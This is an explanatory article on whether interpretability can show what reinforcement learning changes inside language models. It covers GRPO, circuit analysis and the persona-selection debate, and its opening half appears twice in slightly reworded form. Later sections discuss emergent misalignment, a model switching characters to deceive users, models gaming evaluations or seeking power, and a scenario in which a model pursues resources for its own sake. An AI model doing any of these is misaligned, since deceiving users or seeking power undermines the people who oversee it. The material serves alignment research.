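# Can interpretability tools tell what reinforcement learning changed inside a language model?

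## What does it mean to say that reinforcement learning built a new circuit?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after a model has learned to continue text. Afterwards the model often has habits that it seldom showed before, such as stopping halfway through a calculation to redo it. Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, so it could in principle show whether RL produced new mechanisms or only strengthened ones the model had already acquired from text. Researchers have argued for both. The question is hard partly because "new" can mean several things when training doesn't add or remove any parts of the network.

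### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. Each of the model's 32 layers in turn adds its output to the stream, so a result from layer 5 stays available to layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

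Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token, compares it with a key for each earlier token, and converts the matches into proportions called its attention pattern. It then combines those tokens' values in these proportions and adds the result to the stream. The query and key weights determine which tokens a head reads from, and the value and output weights determine what information it moves. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all.

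Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP layer expands the stream into 14,336 intermediate values, damps many of them with a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 4,096 numbers. The nonlinearity lets an MLP respond to two conditions occurring together, such as "this is a sum" and "the total looks wrong", whereas a purely linear layer could only add the evidence for each.

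Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the weights produce on a particular prompt. Some of the difficulty in this field arises because RL changes weights, whereas most interpretability tools examine activations.

### From base model to RL checkpoint

Few developers publish a model as it stood before and after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does so for its Tulu-3 models, and its *Welcome to Open Instruct* lists a downloadable checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for each stage. The 8B pipeline starts with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the base model. Pre-training optimised only the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token in a very large body of text.

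Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model to imitate example answers to user requests. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives the size of Tulu-3's mixture as 939,000 examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The last stage is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution. Ai2 first ran this stage with an older algorithm called PPO, then switched to GRPO for Tulu-3.1-8B, released in February 2025.

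GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and one update goes as follows. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer receives a reward; in the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, this is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

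advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes sixteen answers and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question doesn't push the weights in either direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward.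 The method also uses a clip to limit how much an update can gain from changing any one token's probability, and a penalty to discourage the model from drifting away from a reference model.

With a single reward per answer, every token in the answer gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains the sentence "Let me check that", those words get an advantage of +1.73 whether or not they helped. *DeepSeekMath* also shows that SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO share one form of update, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, and in GRPO it depends mainly on the advantage. None of these objectives specifies a mechanism, so training can raise a token's probability either by amplifying an old circuit or by assembling a new one.

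*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case in which a model began to check its work more during RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model without SFT. It sampled sixteen answers per question and rewarded only correct results and the required format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew longer and contained more verification and reflection, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the reflections. These findings describe the text the model wrote, and describing the computation that produced it requires different terms.

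### Features, circuits and patches

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to represent one concept. If a direction in the residual stream represents "this sum is wrong", the feature is more active the further the stream extends along that direction. Researchers prefer directions to single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more features than its stream has dimensions, provided each feature is active only rarely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from many laboratories, acknowledges that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Without one, a claim to have found a new feature is also imprecise.

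*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) describes a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph that connects the input to the output and is sufficient to produce a given behaviour. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge means that one component's output contributes to the input of a later one. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so almost any earlier component can influence almost any later one to some degree. Edges therefore differ mainly in strength, and an edge described as new may be an existing one that became stronger.

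Researchers can test which components matter for a behaviour with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. Gupta and colleagues study models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to option B once the user adds "I think the answer is B". They run the model on the question with the hint and, at the last token of the prompt, replace one head's output with its output from the run without the hint. If the model returns to the correct answer, the head helped carry the hint's influence. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight well-chosen heads together reversed between 69% and 92% of such switches in held-out tests, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

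A separate run for each patch soon becomes expensive. Llama-3.1-8B has more than half a million pairs of components in which the first could feed the second. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient of the output measure

Suppose a patch would move an activation from 0 to 2, and at 0 each extra unit lowers the logit of option B by 0.5. The estimated effect is then a drop of 1.0. But if the model's response levels off after the first unit, a real patch would lower the logit by only 0.5. Kong and colleagues rank edges using integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two runs to reduce this kind of error.

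### One behaviour, three possible changes

Suppose a model writes "17 + 25 = 43" and carries on, but after RL it writes the same line, then "Wait", and does the sum again. Suppose also that this new habit depends on two components. One is a mismatch detector, a combination of attention heads and MLP units that is active when a stated total differs from the total the model computes. The other is a restart component, which raises the logit of "Wait".

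Under the reuse hypothesis, the base model already has both, with a working connection between them. It could have learned them from forum threads in which people correct their own arithmetic. The signal is too weak to show in the model's ordinary solutions. RL then adjusts the weights that control when the detector becomes active or how large its output is, and leaves the rest of the route unchanged. A modest change can be enough. If "Wait" had a 1% probability and the detector's contribution to its logit grows by 3, the odds rise about twentyfold and the probability rises to roughly 17%.

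Recombination also starts from existing components, but the base model used them for different purposes. The detector may have helped it predict a teacher's comment ("incorrect") on a pupil's homework, and the restart component may have responded to expressions of doubt in a dialogue. The detector had little or no effect on the restart component. RL changes the restart component's input weights so that the detector's direction now activates it. Patching the detector's output in the base model would change the probability of "incorrect" but not the probability of "Wait". After RL, the same patch would change both.

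If RL created a new mechanism, then no component of the base model, on any prompt, computed whether a stated total was correct. Training might have changed the weights of a middle MLP, for example, so that some of its units responded to a wrong total, and later components began to use that response. Before RL, there would be no such signal to patch, whatever the prompt.

Real training could mix all three. The model might also have no detector even after RL. It may just have learned to write "Wait" after any sum, right or wrong, and redo the calculation with the same addition circuit as before. The output would look like checking, but the change inside the model would be in how often an old circuit runs.

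### Criteria for calling a circuit new

RL on a fixed architecture adds no attention heads or MLP layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads both before and after post-training, so a "new component" can only be an existing one that has taken on a new role. This is one of at least four criteria for calling a circuit new, and they lead to different conclusions about the arithmetic example.

| Does the change count as new? | Reuse | Recombination | New mechanism |
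|---|---|---|---|
| Component: a part joins the circuit for this behaviour | no | yes | yes |
| Connection: one part begins to drive another | no | yes | yes |
| Function: a part computes something that no part computed before | no | no | yes |
| Threshold: an effect passes a set strength | yes | yes | yes |

Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still reach opposite conclusions about whether training built a new circuit. Almost any successful training run will produce one by the threshold definition, but a researcher who requires a new function may never find one.

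Kong and colleagues measured the first two rows for another kind of post-training. They studied ordinary language models that other researchers had converted into masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. For each model, they kept the 1,000 edges and 100 components with the highest attribution scores, then computed the overlap before and after conversion as a share of all items in either list. On a task about which of two years is later, the overlap for one pair of models was 0.290 for edges and 0.515 for components, or about 450 of the 1,000 edges and 68 of the 100 components. Judged by its components, the mechanism is mostly old, but more than half of its connections are new. On a task about tracking names in a sentence, the same pair kept a larger share of its edges (about 32%) than of its components (19%). Kong and colleagues describe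 these lists as summaries of the highest-scoring structure, not complete circuits.

The lists also show how a comparison can depend on an unstated threshold. An edge that moves from rank 1,001 to rank 999 appears only in the second list, although its strength has barely changed. Nearly every edge has some strength, so any claim that a connection is new depends on a cutoff like this one and means little unless the cutoff is stated.

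Function seems to be the criterion closest to what people mean by a new mechanism, but whether a function counts as new depends on how specifically we describe it. For example, an MLP might compare any two quantities for equality in the base model and, after RL, compare a stated total with a computed one. Its function is old if we describe it as "compares two quantities" but new if we describe it as "checks addition". I see no neutral way to choose the level of detail.

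## What does it mean to say that reinforcement learning built a new circuit?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after a model has learned to continue text, and the model often comes out with habits it seldom showed before, such as stopping halfway through a calculation to work it out again. Training may have built new machinery inside the model, or it may only have strengthened machinery the model had already acquired from text. Researchers have argued for both. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, could in principle show which happened. The question is hard partly because "new" can mean several things when the network has the same parts before and after training.

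### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. Each of the model's 32 layers in turn adds its output to the stream, so a result from layer 5 stays available to layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

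Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token, compares it with a key for each token up to that point, and turns the matches into a set of proportions called its attention pattern. It then mixes the values of those tokens in these proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. The query and key weights therefore determine which tokens a head draws from, and the value and output weights determine what information it moves. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all.

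Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, each one expands the stream's 4,096 numbers into 14,336 intermediate values, damps many of these with a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 4,096 numbers. The nonlinearity lets an MLP respond to a combination of conditions, such as "this is a sum and the total looks wrong", whereas a purely linear layer could only add the two pieces of evidence.

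Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values those weights produce on a particular prompt. RL changes the weights, but most interpretability tools examine activations, which causes some of the difficulty in this field.

### From base model to RL checkpoint

Few developers publish copies of a model from before and after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does so for its Tulu-3 models, and its *Welcome to Open Instruct* lists a downloadable checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for each stage. The 8B pipeline starts with Meta's base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Pre-training optimised only the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token in a very large body of text.

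Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model to imitate example answers to user requests. Tulu-3's mixture has 939,000 examples, according to *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. In the last stage, RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution. Ai2 first ran this stage with an older algorithm, PPO, then switched to GRPO for Tulu-3.1-8B, which it released in February 2025.

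GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and one update goes as follows. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer receives a reward; in the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, this is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

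advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes sixteen answers and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If only one of the sixteen were right, its advantage would be about +3.87. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question's rewards have no effect on the update. Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The method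 also uses clipping to limit how much an update can gain from changing any one token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model.

With a single reward per answer, every token in the answer gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains the sentence "Let me check that", those words get the same +1.73 as the rest, whether or not they helped. *DeepSeekMath* shows that SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO share one form of update, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, and in GRPO it depends mainly on the advantage. None of these objectives includes a term for the mechanism that produces the tokens, so they favor any weight change that makes tokens with positive coefficients more likely, whether it amplifies an existing circuit or builds a new one.

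*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case in which checking increased during RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by skipping SFT and applying GRPO directly to a base model. It sampled sixteen answers per question and rewarded only correct results and the required format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew longer and contained more verification and reflection, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the reflections. These observations describe the text that the model wrote, and describing what produced that text requires separate terms.

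### Features, circuits and patches

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. If a direction in the residual stream stands for "this sum is wrong", the feature is more active the further the activations extend along that direction. Researchers prefer directions to single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. The field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concedes, so a claim to have found a new feature is also imprecise.

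"Circuit" has a more workable definition. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) describes it as a part of the model's computational graph that connects the input to the output and is enough to produce a given behaviour. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge means that one component's output contributes to a later one's input. Since every component adds its output to the same stream, almost any earlier component can influence almost any later one at least slightly. Edges therefore differ much more in strength than in whether they exist, so an edge described as new may be an existing one that became stronger.

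Researchers test which components matter for a behaviour by intervening on them. One method, activation patching, replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. Gupta and colleagues study models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". They run the model on the question with the hint and, at the last token of the prompt, replace one attention head's output with its output from a run without the hint. If the answer returns to the correct option, the head helped carry the hint's influence. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight well-chosen heads together reversed between 69% and 92% of these switches in held-out tests, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

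A separate run for each patch soon becomes expensive. Llama-3.1-8B has more than half a million pairs of components in which the first could feed the second. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient of the output measure

Suppose a patch would raise an activation from 0 to 2, and at 0 each extra unit lowers the logit of option B by 0.5. The estimated drop is then 1.0. But if the logit stops falling after the first unit, a real patch would lower it by only 0.5. Kong and colleagues rank edges using a refinement with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two runs to reduce this kind of error.

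### One behaviour, three possible changes

Suppose a model writes "17 + 25 = 43" and carries on. After RL, it writes the same line, then "Wait", and does the sum again. Suppose also that this new habit depends on two components. One is a mismatch detector, some combination of heads and MLP units that is active when a stated total differs from the total the model computes. The other is a restart component, which raises the logit of "Wait".

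Under the reuse hypothesis, the base model already has both parts and a working connection between them. It could have learned them from forum threads in which people correct their own sums, but the signal is too weak to show in the model's ordinary solutions. RL adjusts the weights that control when the detector becomes active or how large its output is, and leaves the rest of the route unchanged. A modest change can be enough. If "Wait" had a probability of 1% and the detector's contribution to its logit grows by 3, the odds rise about twentyfold and the probability reaches roughly 17%.

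Recombination also starts from existing components, but the base model used them for different purposes. The detector may have helped it predict a teacher's comment ("incorrect") on a pupil's homework, and the restart component may have responded to expressions of doubt in a dialogue. The detector had little or no effect on the restart component. RL changes the restart component's input weights so that the detector's direction now activates it. Patching the detector's output would change the probability of "incorrect" both before and after RL, but would change the probability of "Wait" only after RL.

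If RL created a new mechanism, the base model had no detector, meaning that no prompt caused any of its components to compute whether a stated total matched the correct one. Training then changed the weights of, for example, a middle MLP until some of its units responded to a mismatch, and later components learned to use the result. Researchers would therefore find no detector activity to patch in the base model.

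Real training could mix all three. The model might also have no detector even after RL. It may just have learned to write "Wait" after any sum, right or wrong, and redo the calculation with the same addition circuit as before. The output would look like checking, but the internal change would be in how often an old circuit runs.

### Criteria for calling a circuit new

RL on a fixed architecture adds no attention heads or MLP layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads both before and after post-training, so a "new component" can only be an existing one that has taken on a new role. This is one of at least four criteria for calling a circuit new, and they lead to different conclusions about the arithmetic example.

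| Does the change count as new? | Reuse | Recombination | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component: a part joins the circuit for this behaviour | no | yes | yes |
| Connection: one part begins to drive another | no | yes | yes |
| Function: a part computes something that no part computed before | no | no | yes |
| Threshold: an effect passes a set strength | yes | yes | yes |

Researchers could agree on every measurement and still report opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learning built a new circuit, because they use different criteria for "new". If they use the threshold, they will find new circuits after almost any successful training run, but they may never find one if they require a new function.

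Kong and colleagues measured the overlap in components and connections before and after a different kind of post-training. They studied ordinary language models that other researchers had converted into masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. For each model, they kept the 1,000 edges (connections between components) and the 100 components with the highest attribution scores, then computed the overlap between the original and its converted version. On a task in which the model must name a year later than a given one, the overlap for one pair of models was 0.290 for edges and 0.515 for components, as a share of all items in either list. This means the two versions shared about 450 of the 1,000 edges and 68 of the 100 components, so the mechanism is mostly old when measured by components but more than half new when measured by connections.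 On a task about tracking names in a sentence, the same pair kept more of its edges (about 32%) than of its components (19%). Kong and colleagues describe these lists as summaries of the highest-scoring structure, not complete circuits.

The lists also show how a comparison can depend on an unstated cutoff. An edge that moves from rank 1,001 to rank 999 appears only in the second list, although its strength has barely changed. Because nearly every edge has some strength, any claim about a new connection depends on a cutoff and means little unless that cutoff is stated.

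A new function is probably closest to what people mean by a new mechanism, but whether a function counts as new depends on how specifically it is described. Suppose an MLP compared any two quantities for equality in the base model, and after RL it compares a stated total with a computed one. Its function is old if described as "compares two quantities" but new if described as "checks addition". The weights don't determine which description is right, so anyone who claims the function is new has to decide beforehand how specific the description should be.

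To claim that a circuit is new, researchers also have to specify an earlier model and a set of prompts for the comparison. The difference between Llama-3.1-8B and the finished Tulu-3 model includes the effects of SFT and DPO, so isolating the effect of RL requires comparing the DPO checkpoint with the RLVR checkpoint. The prompt format can also change the result. Gupta and colleagues found that four of their six base models could barely answer questions correctly in chat format. In that format, four models seemed to have acquired their susceptibility to hints in post-training, but in plain text, which base models handle well, the increase in susceptibility vanished or reversed in three of the four. We also can't look up what the base model had a chance to learn, because the size and composition of Meta's training corpus are unknown, according to Ai2's model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B*.

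### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a tool's description matches the model's computation, which is a stricter standard than matching its output. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. A person might do this with simple carrying, but the network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A description of the network as carrying digits could have predicted all its answers without correctly describing any of the steps it used to compute them.

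Researchers often test a description of a model's computation by inserting it into the model. They replace the real activations with an interpretability tool's reconstruction, or switch off everything outside the proposed circuit, and measure how well the model still performs. Papers often call the result faithfulness. A poor score is strong evidence against the description, but a good score shows only that the description is sufficient to produce the output on the tested prompts, and several different descriptions may pass. Sharkey and colleagues add that the most popular tools decompose activations and leave the mechanisms that operate on them, which are in the weights, for later analysis. Even an accurate list of the features that appeared during RL would therefore not show what computes them.

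In the arithmetic example, all three hypotheses predict the same text, "Wait" followed by a corrected sum, so checking a description against the output alone cannot show which hypothesis is right. The tool must correctly identify whether the base model separates correct totals from wrong ones and whether that information reaches the restart component. If it misses a weak detector in the base model but finds the same detector after RL has strengthened it, reuse will look like a new mechanism.

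## Which accounts of reinforcement learning are in dispute, and what does each predict?

Much of the disagreement about what RL builds inside a language model is about whether the result resembles a character from the training text. Some researchers think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pre-training, and that post-training mostly picks out one of them and refines it. Others expect enough RL to produce something that resembles no character in the training text. Some people, including some supporters of each view, think present evidence can't settle the matter. These positions don't correspond exactly to reuse, recombination or new mechanism, because a familiar character could depend on new circuits and an alien goal could depend on old ones.

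### A character learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue for selection in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their premise is that predicting text well requires modelling the people in it. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a base model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Marks and colleagues call such simulated characters personas. In their account, post-training refines the persona of the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes in a conversation with a user, and the Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished model behaves.

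A strict version of this idea treats training as Bayesian updating. The base model implicitly gives a weight to each hypothesis about who is speaking, and every training example shifts the weights:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would give this answer

Suppose honest, competent programmers start with a weight of 90%, careless ones with 9% and malicious ones with 1%, and that they leave a security hole in a simple piece of code 0.1%, 4% and 30% of the time, respectively. After one training example with a hole in it, the weights are 12%, 48% and 40%. This shift would explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code begin to express a desire to harm humans. It would also explain why the wider effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, since an honest programmer would then supply it too.

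Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong. If it were literally true, thousands of such examples would move nearly all the weight to whichever character fits them best, but emergently misaligned models behave maliciously only some of the time. The formula also refers only to characters, so it does not specify which circuits change when a character gains weight.

Marks and colleagues expect RL to reuse the characters a language model learned to simulate in pre-training, although RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without them. Networks that began with random weights have learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go from RL without seeing any human games. But a pre-trained language model can already simulate agents with many different goals in many situations, so adjusting which goals it simulates should be easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. Post-training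 for assistants also requires little that the model can't already simulate, because almost all of it consists of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written the Assistant's part. Marks and colleagues also suspect that deep learning tends to adapt an existing mechanism rather than build a second one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

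They also draw on a common view among AI developers that post-training mainly elicits abilities the base model already has. A base model has seen both good and bad code, and it often writes bad code because that is sometimes the likelier continuation. On this view, post-training makes the model write the good code it could already write. But Marks and colleagues call it "very poorly understood" how far post-training is just elicitation, and they cite experimental evidence for and against the view.

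These arguments concern which solution training is likely to find first, and they weaken if no existing character can earn the reward. Marks and colleagues accept this, and expect much larger amounts of post-training to leave more room for agency that doesn't come from a persona. They suggest that human characters might offer little help in training on industrial sensor readings or on running hundreds of factories at once. They have the impression that their account did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially.

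Persona selection allows for new abilities. No character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's private syntax for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach it. Supporters would describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. Researchers therefore could not refute persona selection by finding a new circuit for tool calls, or prove it by finding only old circuits.

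### Operating systems, routers and shoggoths

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They are most concerned with agency, by which they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. They describe a range of views about where agency comes from.

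On the operating system view, the language model is a neutral simulation engine, and only the characters it simulates have agency. Post-training may change the Assistant's traits, or even add something like a filter that blocks sexual content, but it adds no new agent. The shoggoth view, named after a horror-fiction monster often used to depict language models, is at the other extreme. It holds that the model itself has goals, possibly inscrutable ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. If so, knowing the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict what the system does.

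The router view falls between these. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, and this mechanism could pursue an aim that none of the characters has. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned two characters: Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole still deceives the user.

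In terms of circuits, the switch to Bob most resembles recombination, because training connected the two characters and the ability to recognise a question about the Olympics, all of which the model already had. A reader of the post suggested distinguishing the two solutions by training a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) to recognise deception by a character, then checking whether it also detects the switch. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since probes can fail for many other reasons.

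In one of the post's experiments, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written as though by a user, that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to choose, and tails meant a harmful request, which it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

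Post-training therefore changed the predictions even where the model was writing the user's words. A supporter of the shoggoth view can say that the model itself has acquired preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into text that other characters write. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations favour any of these views by much, but they do count one finding against strong shoggoth views, which is that post-trained models usually behave like base models outside a dialogue. For example, without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a data file.

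### Mechanisms unlike any character

Critics in online AI safety forums accept much of this account for small amounts of RL but expect it to fail for large amounts. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RL rewards any behavior that succeeds, whether or not a person would do it. One critic notes that under strong RL pressure, the reasoning that models write before they answer can become harder to read and a less faithful guide to the answer. The critic argues that if RL were only choosing among human-like characters, this reasoning should stay broadly human-like.

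This is some evidence against a simple account of selection, but it concerns the text rather than the mechanism, because a model could write strange shorthand while still solving the task with old circuits. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account predicts readable reasoning. It does so if the model treats the reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, but the model may treat it as scratch work that no character wrote.

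On another account, RL could gradually move a model away from human characters. Suppose the model usually reasons about as well as a very capable person. Because sampling is random, some of its attempts are better than usual and some are worse. Circuits that the model learned by predicting people should be more active on the worse attempts, since the training text has far more writing at that level. RL rewards the better attempts, so it strengthens whatever else contributed to them. Over many rounds, the model would come to rely less on the human-like circuits and more on others.

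This argument depends on the doubtful claim that better attempts come from different circuits. They could come from the same circuits and a luckier sequence of choices, as when an ordinary engineer happens to try the right repair first. RL would then reuse existing circuits by teaching the model to make the lucky choices more often. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to compare the circuits behind good and bad attempts by the same checkpoint, because they can't identify the circuits from the quality of the answers alone. Another participant in the debate expects RL both to strengthen old traits such as diligence and to refine or create circuits for particular kinds of problem. The new circuits would make the model more skilled without giving it goals of its own.

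*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of how advanced AI might develop, describes a more gradual change. After pre-training, its fictional model has circuitry that can simulate any author. Training then fixes some of the inputs to that circuitry so that the model always simulates a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Later training on long tasks distorts this identity. The meaning of "honest" shifts until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. The model first pursues goals such as gathering information and resources as ways to help. But the reasoning that links these goals to helping takes up computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the model comes to pursue the goals for their own sake.

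In the comments under his post, Marks asked whether these goals would be the Assistant's or the language model's. A defender of the scenario answered that they would be the Assistant's throughout, but that the distinction would break down as RL made the model less like a text predictor. Marks then suggested, based on the forelimb comparison, that the Assistant might descend from a pre-trained character but no longer resemble one. A bat's wing has the same bones as a human arm, but the bat uses it to fly. Such a change is reuse by the previous section's component criterion and a new mechanism by the function criterion.

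### Could the opposite finding have counted as support?

One reader objected that most of the evidence for persona selection would have seemed equally supportive if the results had been the opposite. For example, if training on insecure code had not made models malicious, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean no harm, so the model had correctly inferred a careless but decent programmer. The reader wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

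Marks replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness. The answers insert vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, and he estimated that about a sixth of them give every user of a computer full access to a file without being asked to. He also argued that the trained model should be compared with the same model before training, because malicious behaviour can become more common and still be rare.

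The earlier formula shows how they could both be partly right. If malicious programmers start with a weight of only 0.1% and careless ones with 9.9%, one insecure example raises the malicious weight to about 6%. Carelessness is still by far the best explanation, as the reader said, but malice has become almost sixty times as likely. The malicious weight rises as long as malicious programmers leave such holes more often than the average programmer does, but the size of the increase depends on starting weights that nobody has measured.

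Marks also pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The reader conceded that the opposite result would have been harder to explain away. So persona selection does make some predictions about the direction in which behaviour will change, but they are weak, and none of them is about circuits. Marks said he would not have treated an absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the account, though it would have been absurd to treat it as evidence in favour.

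### What each account predicts

The third position follows from this overlap. Marks wrote in the comments that both a character and an agent that is not a character could seek power or game an evaluation, so seeing a model do either doesn't show which is responsible. Studies of model internals have not yet settled the question. Marks and colleagues cite studies in which many features survive post-training and a few appear to be new, but they say they lack good ways to judge how much new learning this represents, or what kind. They also warn that current methods may find reused features more easily than new ones.

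The table gives each account's predictions for a model trained with a large amount of RL. Proponents rarely make predictions about weights or circuits, so those entries are inferences from their main claims. "Same" marks cells in a row that share a prediction.

| | Persona selection | Mechanisms unlike any character | Present evidence can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on tasks like those in training | Higher reward (same) | Higher reward (same) | Higher reward (same) |
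| Behaviour elsewhere | Traits change together, as they would in a recognisable character | Strategies appear that fit no recognisable character | Both sides can explain most of the results |
| Weights | They change, by no stated amount (same) | They change, by no stated amount (same) | They change, by no stated amount (same) |
| Features | Mostly old, with some new ones | The new share grows with the amount of RL | The new share depends on the tool and the cutoff |
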